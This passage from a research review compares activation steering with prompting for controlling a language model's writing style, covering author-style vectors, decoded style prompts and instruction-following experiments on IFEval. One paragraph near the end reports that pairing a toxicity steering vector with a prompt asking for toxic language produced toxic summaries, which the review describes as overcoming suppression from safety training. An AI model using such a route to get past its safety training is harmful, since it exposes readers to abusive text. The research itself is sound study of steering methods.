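Removing a shared direction also tends to create some opposition between the residuals. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but removing their shared direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. The 60% figure alone therefore doesn't show that an author's tone and syntax conflict.

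Steering with the two parts separately gives better evidence that the residuals matter. At a fixed strength, the backbone alone gave a StyleCAV similarity of 0.267. Adding the merged residuals raised it to 0.339, and adding 1.5 times as much raised it to 0.359. Reversing the residuals lowered it to 0.153. Without the backbone, the residuals gave −0.166, about as low as unsteered text scored in a similar test. The residuals evidently contain some of the author's style, but they help only when added to the backbone.

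It is less clear that the backbone represents the author. Every aspect vector starts from the same samples and subtracts text written by the same model, so the direction they share must include whatever separates that person's writing from the model's. Some of that difference will be particular to the person, but some may be common to most people on Reddit. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the model that produces the rewrites may contribute to the backbone.

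There may also be no single direction that represents an author. Popp and colleagues made vectors for their researchers in two ways, by subtracting neutral abstracts and by training a network to predict a vector from three samples. The two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular but worked about equally well for imitating the researchers' writing.

### How much the extra aspects add

The table gives results for Llama on the Reddit development set. The first column is cosine similarity to the author's style, according to StyleCAV, and the second is cosine similarity to the meaning of the source.

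| Steering vector | Style | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Four aspects, merged by size and agreement | 0.485 | 0.694 |
| Four aspects, averaged | 0.442 | 0.659 |
| All seven aspects, merged | 0.388 | 0.713 |
| Figurative language and tone, merged | 0.483 | 0.663 |
| Figurative language alone | 0.463 | 0.685 |
| Tone alone | 0.427 | 0.665 |
| Surface features alone | 0.103 | 0.692 |
| Samples minus a neutral rewrite | 0.055 | 0.799 |

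Merging the vectors by size and agreement works better than averaging them, as the researchers expected. But most of the improvement over the neutral rewrite comes from the first aspect, figurative language. Reversing it alone raises the score from 0.055 to 0.463. Reversing three more aspects adds only 0.022, and using all seven makes the result worse. Using opposite rewrites therefore seems to matter more on this model than the number of vectors.

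One reason may be that the aspects overlap. In a check with GPT-4.1, tone was the main change in 94% of the rewrites meant to alter tone. The figure was only 51% for figurative language and 26% for structure. A "figurative language" vector may therefore also contain a good deal of tone and vocabulary.

On Qwen3-4B, a single vector based on neutral rewrites worked much better. In the main tests, A3S had slightly higher StyleCAV scores than the single vector, with 0.678 versus 0.655 on Reddit comments, 0.756 versus 0.737 on tweets, and 0.715 versus 0.701 on longer posts. This is modest support for the idea that an author's style needs several vectors. These scores rescale the cosine similarity c to (1 + c) / 2, so they are higher than the development scores.

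### The comparison with prompts

Tran and colleagues tested four ways of prompting. The simplest showed the model the author's samples and asked it to imitate them. The others first had the model describe the style of the samples, then rewrite the source to fit the description. Two of these, STYLL and RG, came from earlier work. The third, the aspect prompt, asked about much the same aspects as A3S and condensed the answers into a list of adjectives.

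The table gives the results for Qwen on Reddit. Overlap is the ROUGE-L score between the output and the author's samples, so a high value indicates copying. Length is relative to the source text. TinyStyler is a smaller model trained to rewrite text in a given style.

| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | Meaning | Overlap | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.3 |
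| STYLL prompt | 0.651 | 0.527 | 0.699 | 0.084 | 13.0 |
| RG prompt | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.796 | 0.074 | 25.6 |
| Aspect prompt | 0.653 | 0.478 | 0.662 | 0.113 | 17.3 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.4 |
| A3S | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.3 |

The simple prompt has a much higher LUAR score than any other method, largely because the model copied the samples. The score measures similarity to the samples, so a model that ignored the source and repeated them would get a perfect score. The researchers reasonably set this result aside, but that leaves no prompt that relies on the samples themselves instead of a description. We don't know how well the simple prompt would have done if the model had been unable to copy.

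The size of A3S's lead over the prompts that describe the style depends on the embedding. With LUAR, A3S scores 0.665 to the prompts' 0.653, and on tweets the lead shrinks to 0.742 to 0.741. With StyleCAV, the lead is much larger, at 0.678 to 0.533. LUAR's sensitivity to topic may explain the difference. A faithful rewrite keeps the source's topic, which usually differs from the target author's, and this could hold all the LUAR scores down to a similar level. If so, StyleCAV is the better measure, and A3S has a real advantage over these prompts.

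### Length and register

On Reddit, the prompted outputs were on average 13 to 26 times as long as the source. Many Reddit comments are only a few words long, so a single paragraph of output can produce a very large ratio. Still, a paragraph of the model's own prose will not resemble the writing of someone who uses fragments, and telling the model to keep to the original length might have helped a great deal.

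Longer posts give a cleaner comparison because all the prompts produced outputs between 0.8 and 1.6 times the length of the source. On Qwen, A3S still scored higher than the best of the three descriptive prompts, with 0.674 to 0.652 on LUAR and 0.715 to 0.612 on StyleCAV. The RG prompt preserved the meaning better (0.926 against 0.863). On Llama, A3S and the aspect prompt were nearly tied on StyleCAV, at 0.640 and 0.638. So length doesn't explain all of A3S's advantage, but that advantage isn't consistent. This test had only 100 examples.

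Some of A3S's success on Reddit comments and tweets may come from making the model casual more than from capturing an individual's style, because those texts are mostly informal. As a control, Tran and colleagues used samples that were simply formal or informal. When Llama had to make formal text informal, A3S scored 0.772 on StyleCAV and the best descriptive prompt scored 0.555. In the other direction, the aspect prompt did better, scoring 0.660 to A3S's 0.568. Chat models write fairly formal prose by default, and a small one may drift back to it even when a prompt asks for slang.

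Some of its outputs are also caricatures. One source text says that the footballer Verratti is practically untouchable, and the target author occasionally shouts in capitals. The steered version begins "VerrATTI IS PRACtically UNTACHOOL!!!!!", which misspells "untouchable" beyond recognition. Another source text argues that the manager Mourinho still sees a role for Wayne Rooney. The steered version drops this argument, doesn't mention Mourinho, and includes "u r soooo wrong lol". A style embedding may still score both outputs highly.

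### Copying in larger models

The A3S experiments used models with three and four billion parameters. Larger models may be better at imitating samples without repeating them. With the simple prompt, overlap with the samples was lower on Qwen (0.411) than on the slightly smaller Llama (0.591), though the two models also differ in other ways.

*EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) measured copying in imitations of 30 literary authors. Prompted GPT-4 copied the least of the methods tested. Its overlap with the authors' books was 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, while a model fine-tuned on the books scored 40.4. But classifiers recognised the intended author in only 23.9% of GPT-4's passages, compared with 53.4% for the fine-tuned model.

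The paper's own method, EDITORS, reached 56.5% with an overlap of 27.1. It first trains an adapter on plain statements of the books' content, uses this adapter to find directions that represent content, and removes those directions from the activations while a second adapter learns the style. This is closer to fine-tuning than to adding a vector, and it needs far more than a few samples.

GPT-4's result shows that a prompted model can avoid copying and still imitate an author poorly. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much more capable. The classifiers were also trained on the same authors' books, so the fine-tuned models' scores may reflect typical names and settings as well as style.

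### What human readers preferred

Tran and colleagues also asked people to compare A3S on Qwen with TinyStyler. For each of 70 Reddit examples, three people saw samples of the target author's writing and two rewrites, and chose the rewrite that matched the samples better. A3S won 114 of the 185 judgments that were not ties (61.6%). TinyStyler's training data came from the same Reddit collection, which should have helped it.

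This is good evidence that readers, and not only an embedding model, can detect the steered style. The study doesn't show how steering compares with prompting, because nobody in it saw a prompted rewrite. The researchers also chose the shortest examples to reduce the amount of reading, and in these a few capitals or a "lol" can determine a reader's judgment.

GPT-4.1 preferred A3S more strongly, choosing it in 71% of untied comparisons on Reddit, 81% on tweets and 94% on longer posts. TinyStyler's outputs on the longer posts were only about a third as long as the source, so the 94% partly reflects TinyStyler stopping too early.

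### Prompts decoded from style embeddings

The descriptive prompts in these experiments depend on how well a small model can describe a style. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (Kim and Jurgens, 2026) shows that models are bad at this and that better prompts exist.

The researchers began with 1,010 short style instructions in 26 categories, such as "use short, punchy words" and "use antithesis for effect". Three language models answered questions while following random combinations of up to ten instructions, which produced 1.8 million texts whose instructions were known. The researchers turned each text into a style embedding and trained a decoder to recover the instructions from it. The decoder is an ordinary language model with a small added network that converts the embedding into a form the model can process. Given a new text, it writes a sentence such as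 "The author uses poetic descriptive style, uses anaphora in sentence beginnings."

Kim and Jurgens compared the recovered instructions with descriptions that a language model wrote after reading the text. Descriptions based on the STYLL and RG prompts matched the true instructions less well than instructions picked at random from the dataset did. Format explains part of this gap, because the random instructions were worded like the true ones and these descriptions were lists of adjectives. But a prompt that asked for the right format also did worse than the random instructions.

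The researchers then used the decoded prompts to have Ministral-8B imitate human writers while answering new questions. They compared these prompts with four others that contained the writer's text and an instruction to write in the same style. The table gives the distance between the style embeddings of the output and the writer's text, so a lower number is better.

| Method | Their own embedding | LUAR | StyleDistance |
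|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded prompt | 27.7 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Best imitation prompt on each measure | 35.5 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| TinyStyler | 54.7 | 11.8 | 14.4 |

The decoded prompts came closest on all three measures, including two embeddings that weren't used to train the decoder. This weakens the argument that prompting can't capture an author's style because the style has no name. Even if the style as a whole has no name, a list of up to ten nameable habits brought the model closer to it than the author's text did.

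It also suggests that a better prompt might have closed much of the gap with A3S, since STYLL and RG, two of the three descriptive prompts that A3S beat, are poor at describing style. Few people would write the decoded prompts by hand, and producing them takes a trained decoder, but they are plain text that any model can follow. They therefore count fully as prompts under meaning (b), where the question is whether any reusable prompt can produce a style.

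No test has compared the two methods directly. Kim and Jurgens had the model answer new questions, while A3S rewrites existing text and has to keep its meaning. Both methods were compared with TinyStyler, but those results don't clearly rank them either. TinyStyler did worse than every imitation prompt in the experiment with human writers, but it beat all the descriptive prompts on StyleCAV in the A3S experiments, where the measure resembles the embedding used to train TinyStyler.

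## Tests of steering and prompting together

The experiments so far mostly compare steering with prompting, but anyone with access to a model's activations can use both at once. Usually this means prompting for a trait and adding a vector for the same trait. A user can also prompt for one property and steer towards another, for example by asking for a proof and steering towards elegant prose. If a combination produced writing that neither method produced alone, this would be some evidence that steering can go beyond prompting, provided that a better prompt couldn't produce the same writing.

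### Vectors that reinforce an instruction

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors with and without the matching instruction in the prompt on Phi-3 Mini, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral 7B. For each instruction, such as "use only lower-case letters", they recorded the model's activations at the last token before the answer. The vector was the mean activation for questions with the instruction minus the mean for questions without it, scaled to length 1.

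For format instructions, they set the strength separately at each token:

strength = (average projection with the instruction) − (current projection).

Suppose the average projection is 10. A token with a projection of 2 gets a strength of 8. If the written instruction has already raised the projection to 7, the strength is 3. If the instruction has raised it to 12, the strength is −2, which pulls the activation back. The vector therefore adds most where the prompt has had the least effect, and it never pushes the activation past the level that the instruction reaches on average, at least along this direction.

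The format test used 163 prompts from IFEval. Without a written instruction, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. With the instruction alone, the models complied 60 to 90% of the time. Adding steering helped noticeably on two of the four models, but the gain was statistically significant only on Phi-3.

The selection procedure made steering unlikely to worsen results. For each instruction, the researchers tried the steering vector at several layers on a separate set of questions and left the vector out if no layer helped. On Gemma-2-9B with the instruction in the prompt, they steered for only six of the 12 format types.

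Some vectors helped only when the prompt also contained the instruction. When the researchers chose layers for Phi-3, they found none at which a vector alone improved the model's use of JSON or made it end with a requested sentence. With the instruction in the prompt, they found a useful layer for each task. This makes sense for the closing sentence, because each prompt asked for a different one and a vector averaged over them can't specify any of them. The vector presumably strengthens the model's tendency to use the wording given in the prompt.

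On Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B, steering alone produced text in capitals or in lower case more reliably than the written instruction did. The poor results for capitals in the 50-behaviour survey may therefore be due more to the steering method than to the style. But in one story written in capitals, Phi-3 got stuck alternating between two sentences about a character's redemption.

### Length limits and banned words

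In the length test, the prompt set a specific limit, such as "at most three sentences", while the vector came from general requests to be brief. By itself, the vector shortened Phi-3's plot for a film from 324 words to 81 at strength 20 and to 23 at strength 40. Stolfo and colleagues then set limits of one to five sentences in the prompt and added the vector at strength 20. The share of answers within the limit rose significantly for all five limits.

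Any push towards brevity helps a model stay under an upper limit on sentences, but an exact number is harder to hit because the answer can also be too short. The researchers tested exact numbers with vectors made from instructions that named the number, and compliance improved significantly for four of the five.

Banning a word is closer to style, since many writers want to keep certain clichés out of a model's prose. One model was told to explain a procedure without the word "step" but wrote "By following these steps". With steering, it wrote "By following this comprehensive guide". The researchers first made vectors from instructions to avoid a word, but many of these made the word more likely. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked better. When the prompt also contained the ban, the improvement from steering was significant on Gemma-2-2B but not on Phi-3.

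They also tried two instructions at once on Phi-3, adding each instruction's vector at its own layer. Compliance with both instructions improved when they paired a format with a length limit, and when they paired lower case with a banned word. They expect conflicting instructions to be harder but did not test any.

### Accuracy and coherence on IFEval

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte ran a similar test, in which they kept the instruction in the prompt and added a vector or replacement model. They also reran the method of Stolfo and colleagues, labelled "target-projection vector" in the table. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, with coherence in brackets. The trained methods in the table all use a likelihood objective.

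| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt + target-projection vector | Prompt + constant vector, one layer | Prompt + constant vectors, all layers | Prompt + replacement, one layer | Prompt + replacement, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 (84.6) | 81.7 (79.3) | 78.9 (83.2) | 86.0 (79.6) | 89.8 (82.2) | 82.8 (80.2) |
| Gemma-2-2b | 66.8 (88.6) | 79.0 (84.0) | 74.2 (87.1) | 82.3 (83.6) | 83.2 (84.5) | 86.4 (84.6) |
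| Mistral-7B | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.5 (80.6) | 77.6 (77.3) | 77.9 (73.5) | 85.5 (75.5) | 82.0 (76.0) |
| Gemma-2-9b | 85.7 (94.8) | 88.7 (94.6) | 91.5 (94.3) | 84.8 (91.0) | 93.1 (94.6) | 87.6 (80.0) |

The single-layer replacement gives the best overall results. It raises accuracy by 16 to 24 points on the three smaller models and by 7 on Gemma-2-9b, where coherence barely falls. On Gemma-2-2b, accuracy rises from 66.8 to 83.2 while coherence falls from 88.6 to 84.5.

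Coherence drops most, by almost 15 points, when the replacement acts at every layer of Gemma-2-9b, while accuracy rises by only 2. Constant vectors at every layer of the same model lower both scores. Mistral loses 4 to 8 points of coherence with every trained method in the table. One possible reason for these losses is that the researchers trained the methods to supply the whole effect of a missing instruction, so when the prompt also includes the instruction, the effect is applied twice.

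Some of the lost coherence may come from following the instruction, not from damage to the model. Phi-3's coherence is 92.4 with neither an instruction nor steering, and the written instruction alone lowers it to 84.6. The judge may rate answers in JSON or without capitals as less coherent. On Phi-3, coherence falls by about 0.13 points for each point of accuracy the prompt adds, and by about 0.14 for each point the single-layer replacement adds. On Mistral, the figures are 0.16 and 0.25, so steering probably does some additional damage to that model.

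### Sentiment, readability and toxicity in summaries

Braun and colleagues tested the combination on properties closer to style. They paired positive steering strengths with a prompt that encouraged the property, and negative strengths with one that discouraged it. On Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with the matching prompt shifted average sentiment by about 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, while steering alone needed about 1.5 for a similar shift. The advantage of combining the two shrank at higher strengths.

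It is hard to tell how much of this shift came from the vector, because the researchers used a neutral prompt at strength 0, so moving from 0 to 0.5 changes both the prompt and the vector. On the one-billion-parameter Llama, the encouraging prompt alone had raised sentiment by 0.35, and they found that larger models responded more strongly to prompts. The prompt could therefore account for most of the shift on Gemma 12B. The readability results also point this way, because much of the change came where the prompt switched. Braun and colleagues attribute this to larger models following instructions better.

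The paper's examples show a wide range of styles. One source article reports a warning from the World Bank's president about the American debt limit. With a prompt for simple language and a strength of 1, Llama 3B wrote that the US was "close to causing a big economic problem". With a prompt for complex language and a strength of −1, it wrote that the country was "precipitating a global economic calamity". The second version is more elaborate, but it uses "precipitate" or a related word four times in two sentences, and it states as fact what the article reported as a warning. The paper includes no version of this summary made with only the prompt or only the vector.

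Toxicity is the clearest case where steering and prompting together achieve more than either does alone. In Llama 3B, toxicity rose strongly at moderate steering strengths only when the prompt also asked for toxic language. The steering vector alone had little effect until it was strong enough to damage the text. The combination produced toxic summaries without the text breaking down completely, although at strengths of 1.5 and above it also did unacceptable damage.

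At the same steering strength, combining the methods can also damage a summary more than steering alone. On a small Qwen model, for example, summaries that were both steered and prompted towards a topic resembled the reference summaries less than those that were only steered, especially at strengths above 1. Braun and colleagues still conclude that combining the methods gives the best balance of control and quality, because a moderate strength is enough.

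### Why combining helps

The simplest explanation is that the prompt and the vector each push the model part of the way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* predicts that such effects add up in log odds, so a small push changes the model's behavior most when the model is close to even odds.

The results for the constant vector in the IFEval test fit this explanation. Used alone at one layer, the vector had almost no effect on Phi-3 or either Gemma model. With the instruction in the prompt, it added about 6 to 7 points on each. Since the vector almost never works alone, it must be helping mostly in cases where the prompt nearly succeeded. A gain of 6 points is only about ten prompts in a set of 163, but it is less likely to be chance when all three models show a similar gain.

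The single-layer replacement works well by itself, so its gains have another possible explanation: it may succeed on different prompts from the written instruction. On Phi-3, the instruction alone fails 27.5% of the time and the replacement alone fails 37.2% of the time. If these failures were unrelated, both would fail on

0.275 × 0.372 = 10.2%

of the prompts. A combination that succeeded whenever either method would have succeeded alone would then reach 89.8%, which is exactly the measured figure. The same calculation comes close for the other models:

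| Model | Expected if failures are unrelated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.8 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 95.2 | 93.1 |

The combination therefore does about as well as two independent attempts at the same task would. The figures are averages over many kinds of instruction, so other patterns of success could give the same totals. But the results can be explained without assuming that the two methods together can do something that neither can do alone.

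Combining the two methods may also help because it allows weaker steering. If the prompt already produces part of a style, the vector has to supply only the rest. Braun and colleagues used an LLM judge to check their automatic measures, and it rated the fluency of steered summaries at 0.99 out of 1 for a strength of 0.5, but at 0.69 for 1.5. Using the lower strength could therefore avoid a large loss of quality. A proper test would adjust the strength until the combination and the vector alone expressed a trait equally, then compare the quality of the texts. Heyman and Vandeputte kept the strength at 1 throughout the IFEval test, so their results can't show whether a weaker vector would have been enough.

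Instructions may also lose their effect over a long answer. Earlier research found that models drift from an instruction as their answers get longer, which is partly why Stolfo and colleagues steer at every token. A vector applied this way doesn't get further away as the text grows, so it might keep a style steady through a long essay.

None of these experiments directly tests whether steering helps because prompted instructions fade, and some of the gains appear in short outputs, where an instruction has little time to fade. The brevity vector helped even when the limit was a single sentence. The summaries in the sentiment and readability tests were at most 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words. To test for fading, researchers could ask a model for a long story in a certain style and score each page separately. If fading explains the benefit, the steered and unsteered stories should start out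 alike and then diverge.

The vector may also make up for a model's weakness at following instructions. Stolfo and colleagues took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of two Gemma models and added them to the base versions, which have not had this training. The base models then followed instructions better, even when the prompt already contained the instruction. On the smaller model, these vectors worked better than vectors from the base model. If this is the main reason that combining steering with prompting helps, the benefit should shrink as models get better at following instructions. The smaller gain on Gemma-2-9b in the IFEval test is consistent with that.

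### Whether a better prompt would do as well

All three experiments compare the combination with a fairly plain prompt. Braun and colleagues added one short phrase to a request for a summary, such as "using simple and easy to understand language". A prompt that asked for a summary suitable for a ten-year-old and included two examples might have simplified the text as much as the vector did.

The IFEval instructions are already explicit, so there is less to gain from rewording them. A user could still repeat the instruction after the question or show the model a correct answer. Because a script can check whether an answer complies, a user could also have the model retry after a failure. If combining steering and prompting works like two independent attempts, a second attempt with the same prompt is an obvious comparison. The second attempt would do worse than the combination if the model kept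 failing on the same questions.

A better prompt is least likely to help when the prompt's own wording causes the problem. A prompt that bans "step" has to mention or describe the word, which may make the model more likely to use it. Subtracting a vector avoids this. A user could instead ask for "stages" or "a guide" without mentioning "step", but this would be impractical for a long list of clichés.

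### More of a known style or a new one

The vectors in these experiments are poorly suited to producing new styles. The target-projection method steers toward the average level a written instruction produces, and the replacement models learn from prompted answers. In both cases the vector reproduces what a prompt can already do, so adding it to a prompt should mainly make the same result more reliable.

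The measures used in these experiments also would not detect an unfamiliar style. An IFEval script checks whether an answer contains a comma, and a sentiment classifier rates how positive a summary is. Higher scores mean more frequent compliance or a stronger version of a known property, both of which fall under meaning (c).

The toxic summaries come closest to a new kind of output, since the prompt alone mostly failed to produce them, as did the vector alone at moderate strengths. But the combination seems to overcome a restriction more than create a style. Toxic language is common in training data, and Braun and colleagues think safety training suppresses it. A model without that training might well write the same summaries when asked.

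Using the prompt and the vector for different purposes is more promising. The length test did this simply, using the prompt to specify a number and the vector to encourage brevity in general. A more ambitious test could put samples of an author's writing in the prompt, to show the model particular phrases and rhythms, and add a vector for a quality that the samples fail to bring out. It would need a control prompt that asks for that quality in words, and readers to judge the results across many subjects. If readers consistently preferred the steered texts even when the control used the best available prompt, that would be evidence for meaning (b).
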